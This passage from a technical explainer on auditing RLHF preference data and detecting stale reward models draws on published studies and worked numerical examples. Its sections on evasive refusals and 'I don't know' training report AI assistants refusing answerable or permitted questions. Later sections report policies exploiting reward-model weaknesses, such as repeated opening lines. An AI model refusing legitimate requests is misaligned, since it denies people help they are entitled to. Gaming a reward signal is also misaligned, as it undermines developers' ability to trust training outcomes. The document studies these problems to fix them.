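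Copying therefore lost most of its value as the models improved, but labellers did not start to prefer summaries that copied less. In the hedging example, by contrast, the preference reversed. A reward model fitted to the weakest model's pairs would have needlessly pushed the best model towards copying.

### Evasive refusals

Early assistants could usually manage only two recognisable responses to a dangerous or contentious request: complying or saying they couldn't answer. Labellers who cared about harm had good reason to pick the second. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests in the company's earlier data. The resulting assistant often declined contentious questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. For the new project, Anthropic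 told crowdworkers to prefer harmless answers that engaged with the request over equally harmless evasive ones.

That instruction helps only if the model sometimes writes a thoughtful refusal that labellers can choose over an evasive response. A more capable model is more likely to write one. But Anthropic changed the models and the instructions together, so its account does not show how much of the change in labels came from the models.

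Unnecessary refusals remain a problem in newer systems. *CharacterFlywheel* follows 15 versions of Meta's social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On conversations from internal testing, the fifth and sixth versions wrongly refused more than 30% of the time, and the rate settled around 20% by the last version. On conversations with users, it fell from over 20% to under 5%. Meta's team attributes the peaks to over-cautious safety tuning and does not trace them to an older model's responses. The team also stopped relying on preferences alone to detect the problem, and now regularly asks annotators a separate question about whether a response is a false refusal.

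Hedging is a milder form of caution. In the studies described earlier, AI judges favoured padded, hedged answers, but reward models marked hedged answers down. None of those studies compares labels on a weak model's hedged answers with labels on a strong model's, so the central hedging example is still a prediction. An audit should check for bias for or against hedging.

### "I don't know" as the preferred answer

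Whether "I don't know" is a good answer depends on the model that gives it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built their data to reflect this. They asked Meta's open assistant Llama-2-7b-chat each of about 88,000 trivia questions ten times. If all ten answers were correct, they counted the question as known and used one of those answers as the target. Otherwise, they used a fixed sentence admitting ignorance.

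They also made preference pairs. For a known question, they marked the correct answer as chosen and an admission of ignorance as rejected. For an unknown question, they marked the admission as chosen and one of the model's wrong answers as rejected. An admission of ignorance on the same question could therefore be correctly marked as chosen for one model and rejected for another.

To test the effect of labels from another model, Cheng and colleagues built similar datasets from the knowledge gaps of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat and trained the Llama model on each, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often the trained Llama model refused questions that the original Llama model could or could not answer.

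| Model whose gaps determined the training targets | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 43% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61% | 92% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 81% | 97% |

With Baichuan's gaps, the Llama model refused four-fifths of the questions it had reliably answered before. Truthful responses, meaning correct answers plus justified refusals, fell from 75% to 62% of all questions.

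The borrowed sets seem to have done nearly all of this damage by making the model refuse more across the board, rather than by making it worse at telling which questions it knows. In each row, the odds of refusing an unknown question are about seven times the odds of refusing a known one (7.1, 7.4 and 6.7). The Llama model therefore separated the two kinds of question about equally well in every case, but it refused far more of both when trained on the borrowed sets. Cheng and colleagues point out that the Mistral and Baichuan sets also contained more refusals, which could produce this pattern.

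A higher refusal rate is still a transferred weakness if the extra refusals come from gaps in the other model's knowledge. But the three models are similar in size, so the experiment does not test a move to a more capable model. The right refusal rate can be much lower for a larger model. After training on targets made from its own answers, the 7B model refused 65% of test questions, while Llama-2-70b-chat refused 33%. Training the 70B model on the 7B model's targets would probably teach it to refuse many questions it can answer, though Cheng and colleagues did not report that experiment.

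The definition of knowing also affects the number of refusals. Cheng and colleagues counted a question as unknown even if the model got it right nine times out of ten, and looser thresholds led to fewer refusals. Two datasets can therefore differ in their refusals because they used different thresholds, even if the models know the same things.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a related method that suggests how to separate these influences. Its training examples keep the correct answer and add "I am sure" if the model's own answer matched it, or "I am unsure" if it didn't. One variant instead asked the model each question ten times, measured how much its answers varied, and marked the most uncertain half of the questions as unsure, whichever model was used. If researchers exchanged these training sets between models, any damage would have to come from which questions were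 marked unsure, since the number of unsure labels would be equal.

More recent work suggests that refusal habits depend heavily on training. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu et al., 2025) introduces a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The paper estimates the index by running a test twice. The model may refuse questions on the first run but must answer those same questions on the second, which shows how many it could have answered correctly. Across 16 models, refusals were often unreliable even when factual accuracy was high, and a model's family predicted the index better than its size did. We would expect family to matter if refusal behaviour comes partly from training data, but models in a family also share much else.

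An old "I don't know" set may also fail to cover a new model's mistakes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what the model knows about the subject from false answers that do not. The researchers trained models to refuse questions that led to the second kind of false answer, while keeping their correct answers to other questions. On questions that led to the first kind, the refusal rate dropped to 28% in one test. If a stronger model's remaining errors are mostly of the first kind, old data could teach it to refuse questions it can answer while doing little about the ones it gets wrong.

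### Step labels in mathematics

Some reward models score each step of a mathematical solution, not just the final answer. Having people label the steps is expensive, so developers often generate the labels automatically. They take a partial solution, have a model complete it several times, and check the final answers. If at least one completion reaches the right answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a positive label.

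Such a label records whether one particular model could finish from that point, not whether the step is valid. Suppose that a valid but unusual step leaves a weak model with a 5% chance of finishing correctly. The chance that all of eight attempts fail, giving the step a negative label, is $0.95^8$, or 66%. A stronger model that finishes correctly 60% of the time would almost always give the step a positive label. Training the stronger model on the weak model's labels would favour routine steps over unusual ones, and the stronger model would lose a useful method.

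A stronger completing model removes one kind of false label but adds another, because it is better at recovering from mistakes. If a step contains an error and a weak model recovers from it 2% of the time, eight attempts produce a positive label 15% of the time. If a stronger model recovers 20% of the time, eight attempts produce one 83% of the time.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that reward models trained on these automatic labels generally did worse than ones trained on step labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. The team attributes this to the completing model, which does not reliably show whether a step is correct. Their comparison supports the general criticism but does not isolate the effect of a weak completing model.

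In the hedging example, a labeller who prefers a correct hedged answer is right about that answer whichever model wrote it, but these step labels can be wrong about the step from the start and accurate only as a measure of what the completing model can do.

### Step 1 of an audit: list the attributes

Auditors look for similar patterns in a dataset before anyone reuses it. Meta's routine for its chat models is a practical starting point. *CharacterFlywheel* defines an artifact feature as anything one can compute from a response and the conversation before it. It can be a yes-or-no property, such as whether the response contains "I feel like", or a number, such as its emoji count. Meta's team tracks length, formatting and emoji use, and updates the list as the model changes.

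One way to find attributes that reflect the generating model's failures is to read a sample of its wrong answers and ask what a response could have done to avoid each mistake or soften its effect. For invented facts, the attributes might include copying, hedging, refusing and keeping the answer short. For weak mathematics, they might include working in small, conventional steps.

The language of a response may reflect the generating model's failures, and a list of stylistic features could easily miss it. Meta found that its chat model often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that its reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. If the generating model wrote poor Hindi, annotators may have been right to choose its English, although Meta does not say so. New training examples and extra preference pairs cut the rate of wrong-language replies from 75% to 1.5% on a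 deliberately hard test.

Simple rules can count emojis or words, but detecting tone or sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) usually requires a language model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) allows for both kinds of detector. Each response also needs a record of which model wrote it, because one batch of pairs can mix several sources. Meta's alternative responses, for example, came from a pool of models and from prompts that asked a model to rewrite a response.

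### Step 2: compare chosen and rejected responses for each generating model

Meta compares how common each feature is in chosen and rejected responses. It makes the same comparison between the responses its reward model accepts and those it rejects when selecting training examples. This audit should make the comparison separately for each generating model, because opposite trends can cancel out in an average over several models.

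A useful statistic is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of the attribute, leaving out pairs in which both have the same amount. If the attribute is unrelated to the labels, the share will be about 50%. With $n$ remaining pairs, its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, or 5 percentage points for 100 pairs and 1 point for 2,500. Testing 40 attributes that are unrelated to the labels at the usual 5% threshold will produce about two false positives on average, so a surprising result needs checking on new pairs.

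Comparing responses to the same prompt is safer than comparing scores across prompts. Meta found that longer conversations received lower reward scores whatever the quality of the response. When its team selected prompts with low average scores as "difficult", role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times as often as they should have.

Meta also filters its pairs by constraints such as differences in length and number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying on those features. An audit should look at the pairs before this filtering, because length may seem harmless if the filter has removed the pairs that would show its effect. Filtering can also discard informative pairs, such as a short correct answer that beat a long wrong one.

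### Step 3: repeat the comparison with correctness held equal

An attribute can be more common in chosen responses because judges like it or because it tends to appear alongside something else they like. Looking at pairs in which both responses are correct, or both are wrong, helps distinguish these explanations. The numbers below are invented, and every pair contains one longer and one shorter response.

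| Correct response (invented data) | Old model: pairs | Old model: longer chosen | New model: pairs | New model: longer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer | 300 | 270 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Only the shorter | 100 | 10 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Both | 250 | 125 (50%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Neither | 350 | 175 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 460 (46%) |

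On the old model's pairs, judges chose the longer response 58% of the time overall, but exactly half the time when both responses were correct or both were wrong. They chose longer responses more often only because the old model's longer answers were more often correct. The new model perhaps writes at length when it is unsure, so its longer answers are more often wrong, and judges behaving the same way choose the longer response less than 50% of the time.

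If the longer response had also won 58% of the pairs with equal correctness, the reason might be that judges like length for its own sake, or that longer answers are better in some way other than correctness, such as covering more of the question. Either preference could persist with a more capable model.

When the correctness checker makes mistakes, a small preference can remain, as it did in the hedging example with the 80% accurate estimate. Having people check a few hundred of these pairs would show how often the checker is wrong.

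Some tasks, such as judging which chat response is more engaging, have no correct answer. Meta's annotators make that judgment, but they also mark false refusals and repetitive, templated responses, so an auditor could compare pairs in which neither response has those faults. When exact matches are scarce, an auditor could use regression instead. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* fitted a logistic regression to predict labellers' choices from which model wrote each summary and from the ratio of the two lengths. Setting the lengths equal lowered the best model's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to around 65%.

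### Step 4: edit one attribute and score the response again

The first three steps examine the labels. An auditor can find out what a reward model has learned from them by changing a single attribute of a response and comparing the model's scores before and after the edit. The edit should leave the response's quality unchanged or change it in a known direction.

Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a question is often faithful to the post. Researchers on the summarisation project added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for help. The 1.3B reward model scored the original above the edited version only 34.3% of the time, while the 6.7B model did so 74.5% of the time. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward a closing question even when the post did not call for one.

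In another test, people made small edits to improve summaries, and other people judged the results. When the edit made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, while the 6.7B reward model preferred it 66.0% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the figures were 88.6% for the judges and 89.2% for the reward model. Because the edits changed quality as well as length, the human judgements are needed to tell how much of the reward model's response to length was justified.

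Calculating the correlation between the scores and each attribute over a batch of responses takes less work than editing the responses. Ye and colleagues penalize the square of this correlation when they train a reward model, and an auditor can use the correlation as a rough first check. But a high correlation does not show that a reward model is at fault, because the attribute may go with real quality in that batch, as length does in the old model's column above.

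A policy can also pick up an attribute that its reward model does not score. Meta's team removed every emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The team concluded that the model was copying emojis from earlier turns of the conversation. An audit should therefore include the prompts and check the policy's own responses after each stage of training, as *CharacterFlywheel* recommends.

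### Step 5: flag attributes whose effect changes between models

The last step is to compare the results for different generating models. Attributes that go from helping to hurting deserve attention first. Any change larger than about twice its standard error is also worth flagging, because checking only for reversals would miss copying, which went from 58.0% to 52.7% and never fell clearly below 50%. In the summarisation table, the changes for copying, ROUGE and probability under the supervised model are large enough to flag, but the change for length is not.

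A flag shows that an attribute's relation to the labels changed, but not why. The new pairs may also differ in their prompts, labellers or instructions. To isolate the generating model's effect, the auditor should have the same labellers judge both models' responses to the same prompts under the same instructions. If that is impossible, the auditor can at least limit the comparison to prompts of the same type and note any change in the instructions.

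Meta's emoji problem shows how several causes can overlap. The share of responses with emojis jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions of its chat model. The twelfth version also reduced engagement by 2.9%, and its reward scores showed signs of overoptimisation. Meta then changed its annotation guidelines and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions. If annotators' choices between responses with more and fewer emojis shifted after that, the new guidelines could explain the shift even if the model's abilities had not changed.

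## Testing whether a dataset or reward model has gone stale

Auditors check attributes one at a time. To check whether a reward model's overall judgement is still reliable, developers can test it on comparisons between the current policy's responses.

### The fresh-batch test

One test is to sample two responses per prompt from the current policy and have people label the pairs under the same instructions as before. The old reward model's accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response people chose. Much lower accuracy on these pairs than on held-out pairs from the model's own batch suggests staleness, though it has other possible causes.

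Accuracy measured on a small batch is imprecise because of sampling error. If a reward model is right on 57% of 500 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±4.3 points, just small enough to distinguish 57% from guessing. The margin on a drop in accuracy is wider because the accuracy on the old batch is uncertain too. With 500 pairs in each batch and accuracies near 72% and 57%, it is about ±6 points, and narrowing it to ±3 would take about 1,900 pairs per batch. The true margins are wider if many pairs come from the same conversation or the same annotator.

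Disagreement between labellers also limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. Meta's team measured this for *CharacterFlywheel* by having three annotators judge each pair. Reward models trained on these judgements matched one randomly chosen annotator's label 59–60% of the time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they were right about 71% of the time. A baseline that had not trained on the judgements scored 59% and 67%, so single labels almost completely hid the benefit of training. (Unanimous pairs are also clearer cases, which explains part of the higher scores.)

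It therefore helps to collect several labels for at least some of the fresh pairs. Testers can also train a new reward model on part of the fresh batch and test it on the rest. The new model's accuracy is a rough estimate of what is attainable, and the amount by which the old model falls short of it is the part of its error that new data could fix.

Testing a reward model on tasks with an answer key requires no human labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes experiments in which a language-model judge rewarded a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, without seeing the key. The researchers logged whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers per run was correct. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A judge can therefore stay accurate as a policy changes, at least over a short run on checkable questions.

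Other models can stand in for human labellers when there is no key. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) does this for models that create images and also grade them. It measures how well a frozen grader is holding up at training step $k$ with a rank correlation:

$$\rho(k) = \text{corr}_{\text{Spearman}}\big(R_{\text{frozen}}(z,x),\, R_{\text{panel}}(z,x)\big), \qquad z \sim p_{\theta_k}$$

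Here $z$ is an image that the current model generates for prompt $x$. $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the score from the frozen grader, and $R_{\text{panel}}$ is the score from a panel of outside models that share no parameters with the grader. The correlation between the two scores fell during training. A panel makes it practical to test every checkpoint, but some of the drop could come from the panel's mistakes on unfamiliar images.

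### Four batches of chat comparisons

Meta's team applied the fresh-batch test repeatedly to its social chat models. In late 2024, it trained four reward models, each on all comparisons collected up to a certain date, and tested every model on every batch. In static chat, annotators judge the last response in an existing conversation. In interactive chat, they talk to the character themselves and judge its responses turn by turn. The table gives the accuracies from *CharacterFlywheel*. Bold marks the newest batch in each model's training data.

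| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch | All data to 29 Dec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Static chat** | | | | | |
| 23 September | **0.725** | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.652 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | **0.721** | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | **0.725** | 0.619 | 0.720 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | **0.742** | 0.746 |
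| **Interactive chat** | | | | | |
| 23 September | **0.608** | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| 18 October | 0.634 | **0.644** | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 18 November | 0.645 | 0.624 | **0.628** | 0.546 | 0.632 |
| 29 December | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | **0.669** | 0.650 |

The September model was right on 72.5% of static pairs from its own batch but only 56–58% of pairs from the next three. On interactive pairs, it started at 60.8% and fell to chance. Retraining fixed this each time. For example, the October model scored 72.1% on the October static batch, compared with 57.2% for the September model, but then did just as badly on the November and December batches.

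Pooling the data would have hidden much of the problem. The September model averages 60.8% over the four static batches but scores 65.2% on all the data, so the pool must contain more of the older comparisons. Testers should keep the fresh batch separate.

### What could have caused the drop

After training on both old and new labels, accuracy on the older September static batch went from 72.5% to 71.5%, then rose to 73.2% and finally 74.2%. Meta's team attributes this to its decision to keep the annotation guidelines consistent. If some attribute had switched from helping to hurting, as in the hedging example, one would expect the new labels to conflict with the old ones and training on both to lower accuracy on the old batch.

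This counts against a simple reversal but does not rule one out. The reward models have 70 billion parameters and may be large enough to identify a conversation's batch from its topic or style. They could then learn one preference for September's pairs and the opposite for December's. Every later model also trained on the earlier pairs. A model trained only on December's pairs and tested on September's would be more informative, but Meta's results do not include one.

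The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points at once and then stayed level, which doesn't fit gradual change very well either. If the September comparisons had gradually become outdated as the chat model changed, accuracy should have fallen further with each new batch. The October comparisons didn't help with the November or December batches. Only the November comparisons seem to have helped with a later batch, since the November model scored 61.9% on December's static pairs, compared with 55.5% for the October model. This suggests that a reward model had to learn something specific to most batches. Meta's team likewise concludes that each batch captured fairly distinct preference patterns.

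Meta also fine-tuned all the chat models from the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, so their style and habits could change between versions, but their underlying knowledge probably changed much less. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a more capable base model replaces a weaker one.

Harder pairs can also cause a drop, but they cannot fully explain this one. Suppose that the September model judged clear pairs as well as ever, and that October's batch had more toss-ups, whose labels were effectively random. For accuracy to fall from 72.5% to 57.2%, clear pairs could make up at most 32% of the October batch. Even a perfect judge would then match only about 66% of the labels (all of the 32% and half of the other 68%), but the retrained model matched 72.1%. This argument assumes that the retrained model had not been trained on the test pairs.

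New prompts could have had a larger effect. Meta regularly refreshed its prompts from user traffic, and after the public launch it added image generation to the product. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that reward models for reasoning tasks lose accuracy when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the format of the solutions changes.

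The annotators may also have differed between batches. If each batch came mostly from a different group, a reward model trained on one batch would learn that group's tastes. It would do well on held-out pairs labelled by the same group and badly on pairs labelled by others, and retraining on the newer labels would restore its accuracy. This would produce the same pattern as Meta's table even if the chat model had not changed.

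Experiments with public datasets suggest how much such differences can matter. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons and tested them on other sets of the same kind. Accuracy fell, partly because most of the models had learned from a weaker model's labels. Subtracting that part of the loss from the published averages leaves a gap of about 5.2 points that persisted when the labels were correct. The datasets differed in prompts, response styles and annotation rules, and Le and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences.

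### How to separate the causes

A crossed experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would take 500 prompts from the old batch and 500 from the new one, then sample one pair of responses to each prompt from the old policy and another from the current policy. One group of annotators would label all 2,000 pairs in random order, without knowing which policy wrote them. The researchers would then compare the old reward model's accuracy across the four combinations of prompt batch and policy.

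| Main cause of the drop | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The current policy's responses | Low accuracy on its pairs, for old and new prompts alike |
| The new prompts | Low accuracy on new prompts, whichever policy responds |
| Different annotators or standards | Low accuracy in all four groups, including the old policy's responses to old prompts |

This test requires a copy of the old policy. If a developer no longer has one, the current annotators can at least relabel a few hundred of the original pairs. Low agreement with the original labels would suggest that the annotators or the instructions have changed.

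If the current policy's responses explain the reward model's drop in accuracy, testers next need to find out whether the new pairs are just closer in quality or whether some attribute no longer relates to quality as it did. Annotators can record how strongly they prefer each choice, so that testers can compare old and new pairs with equally clear differences. Testers can also split the new pairs by whether the chosen response has more or less of a flagged attribute, such as hedging. A reward model that has learned an outdated preference for hedging should do well when the chosen response hedges more and fall below 50% accuracy when it hedges less. Harder pairs would push both figures towards 50%.

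A more direct test for conflicting preferences is to train a reward model on the new pairs alone and measure its accuracy on old pairs that differ mainly in the flagged attribute. If accuracy falls below 50%, the two batches contain opposite preferences. To check whether a large reward model has learned separate preferences for each batch, testers can train a simple classifier to predict the batch from the text. If the classifier does no better than chance, the reward model is much less likely to have learned separate preferences.

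### Earlier evidence from other models' responses

In 2023, Meta's developers tested several outside reward models and judges on responses from Llama 2-Chat, using 1,000 comparisons set aside from each batch. The table gives percentage accuracy on these comparisons and on two public datasets.

| Reward model or judge | Llama 2-Chat, helpfulness | Llama 2-Chat, safety | Anthropic Helpful | Stanford Human Preferences |
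|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted as a judge | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 65.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

Two public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant, scored about 67% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but close to chance on Llama 2-Chat's. Meta's own helpfulness model also did much worse on the Llama 2-Chat pairs (63.2%) than on Anthropic's (72.0%), so the Llama 2-Chat pairs were probably harder in general. The public models' drop may therefore not be entirely a failure to transfer, though they still scored about 10 points below Meta's model on the Llama 2-Chat pairs.

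Over 14 weekly batches, annotators also rated a sharply growing share of their choices as "negligibly better" or unsure, and a shrinking share as "significantly better". The developers attributed this to improved models now writing both responses, since two good answers are hard to rank. They had also asked annotators to write increasingly complex prompts.

Meta's results suggest how much a reward model's accuracy can drop when the responses in each pair are closer in quality. Its helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of pairs where one response was "significantly better", 67.5% where one was "better", 60.9% where one was "slightly better" and 54.7% of the least clear pairs. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, overall accuracy would be 66.0%. If the shares shifted to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order, it would drop to 61.7%.

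In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) first trained a reward model on responses from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. On pairs of responses from the model they wanted to improve, it agreed with human labellers only 56% of the time. This suggests that preferences may transfer badly between models. It doesn't show that the training data came from a weaker model, because some of the source models were probably more capable than the one being improved.

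Their later measurements show that an average can hide low accuracy on some kinds of pairs. Longer responses won most of the comparisons in their data, so they trained a reward model on a set balanced for length and measured its accuracy separately on pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter one. On tasks that involved extracting information from a text, its accuracy on held-out pairs from the other models was 76.8% when the better response was longer and 74.4% when it was shorter. On the target model's pairs, accuracy was 74.6% when the better response was longer but only 36.4% when it was shorter. When the better response was shorter, accuracy on the target model's pairs was below 50% in seven of ten types of task.

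The reward model therefore relied much more on length when judging the target model's responses. This is roughly what we would expect from a spurious attribute that had worked well enough on the original pairs. But the held-out pairs and the target model's pairs may also have differed in their prompts and labellers.

### When the data is sound but the reward model does not fit

Developers who move to a new base model often still have a reward model built from the old one. Results from reinforcement learning suggest that this mismatch can cause problems even if the reward model was trained on sound comparisons.

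In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models built from the same starting model as the policy, with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, all raised its average to about the DPO level. Reward models built from a different starting model often failed to improve it, including some with top benchmark scores. Results also dropped considerably when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

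The mismatch occurred even between closely related models. Some of the unsuccessful reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model as Tulu 3. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They recommend applying the recipe for a good reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

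The same approach can help distinguish stale data from an unsuitable reward model. A developer can train a new reward model on the old comparisons, starting from the new base model, and run the fresh-batch test on both reward models. If the new one does well and the original does badly, the comparisons are probably still usable. If both do badly but a reward model trained on fresh pairs does well, the old data is more likely the problem.

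Accuracy alone may not reveal a mismatch, since some of the unsuccessful reward models scored very well on benchmarks. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a model could pick the best of 16 finished responses. They were much worse at predicting results in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing in response to the reward model's scores.

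### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not necessarily produce better models after reinforcement learning. A year earlier, the Llama 2-Chat developers had expected that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model would directly produce a better chat model.

Some reward model errors affect training more than others. For example, one reward model might be wrong on 20% of pairs, with errors scattered at random, while another is wrong on only 15% but always overrates responses with a particular opening line. The second is more accurate on a fixed set of pairs in which few responses have that opening. But a policy trained against it can learn to use the opening every time, and that error will then affect every response.

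More relevant test pairs seem to better predict how well a reward model will work in training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a separate copy on each set of labels with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes on these copies from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The reward models' accuracy on earlier human votes between 20 leading models correlated at 0.77 with the final results. Their rankings on the original RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with those results.

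This supports testing on recent human comparisons, but nine reward models are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval for their correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The earlier and final votes also came from users of the same website, so the test may have worked partly because it measured that audience's tastes. Frick and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation, up to 0.80, when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

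More recently, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) followed reward models through training, comparing two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while "Answer-Only" judges just state their choice. The reference was a larger 32B model, trained on Reddit votes, which supplied the labels for training and testing the judges and rated the policies trained with those judges.

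The Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test pairs at every size. For training, the researchers used an online form of DPO, in which the current policy produces new pairs for the judge to label. In this training, policies trained with the Answer-Only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

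Accuracy also didn't reliably track progress within a single judge's training. One Thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. In another case, training a 4B Thinking judge raised the peak rating of the policy that learned from it, but that policy then fell from 803 to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original, much less accurate judge was at 542. Stopping at the right time would have favoured the trained judge, so the length of a training run can change which judge looks better.

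These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train against. The Thinking judges were also trained with reinforcement learning, while the Answer-Only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reference was itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, and it may have had similar preferences to the Answer-Only judges. When a different model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm an advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with an Answer-Only judge began with the same line.

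The reference could itself have gone stale during the experiment, because it was trained on human-written stories and then used to rate increasingly unusual machine-written ones. But the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness holds whether or not its ratings matched those of human readers, because both were measured against the same reference. Picking judges by their accuracy on the fixed pairs would usually have led to policies that the reference rated lower.

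A fresh batch also becomes fixed once people have labelled it, and the policy begins to move away from it as soon as training resumes. Developers can reduce this problem by labelling new samples at several points during training. To choose between candidate reward models, they can briefly train a policy with each one and have people compare the resulting policies. This takes more work than measuring accuracy, but it also tests how each reward model behaves on responses that the policy learns to produce because they score well.

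## Collecting new comparisons from the current model

If old comparisons no longer fit the current policy, its developers can collect new ones. In iterated RLHF, they do this repeatedly. After each batch, they train a new reward model, use it to train the policy further, and then use the improved policy to generate responses for the next batch.

### One round of iterated RLHF

A round usually goes like this:

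1. Choose one or more checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and a set of prompts, and sample at least two responses to each prompt.
2. Ask people to compare the responses.
3. Train a new reward model, usually on the new and old comparisons together.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, stopping before overoptimisation does much damage.
5. Compare the result with the previous policy, and decide whether another round is worth the cost.

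Keeping the old comparisons in step 3 is a choice of its own, which Wolf and colleagues studied in simulations.

When developers switch to a new base model, the checkpoint they sample from can determine how useful the new comparisons are. The strong model in the hedging example starts out answering confidently half the time. If its developers first train it against the old reward model, it will hedge more, so fewer new pairs will contain one confident and one hedged answer. Only these mixed pairs can show which kind of answer labellers now prefer. In the example, labellers pick the confident answer in 65% of them. It takes about 45 mixed pairs for a result of 65% to lie two standard errors above 50%, and about twice as many to detect the preference reliably. The table assumes that the developers sample the two responses in each pair independently.

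| When the developers sample the strong model | Confident answers | Mixed pairs | Total pairs needed for 45 mixed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the old reward model | 50% | 50% | 90 |
| After training with β = 0.5 | 22% | 35% | 130 |
| After training with β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,000 |

A lower β lets the policy follow the old reward model more closely. Developers can avoid this by sampling from the new model after supervised fine-tuning but before any training against the old reward model.

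### Labelling while the policy trains

In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout reinforcement learning. They trained a reward model before the policy's first update and retrained it 19 more times along the way. Each retraining started again from the original language model and went once through all the labels collected so far. The number of labels required before the policy wrote its $n$th response was

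$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ is the final number, and $N_\pi$ is the total number of responses in training, two million. By the halfway point of training, labellers had to have supplied 75% of the $N - N_0$ labels due after the start. Training paused if they fell behind.

For comparison, the researchers trained "offline" policies, whose reward models used only labels on the original model's responses. Labellers then compared the online and offline policies on 1,024 prompts per task.

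| Task | Labels used for each policy | Prompts on which the online policy won |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for Reddit posts, without explanation. With 1,024 posts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so random variation in which posts were chosen would not account for the difference. The 64% figure is safer to use because it appears with the details of the evaluation.

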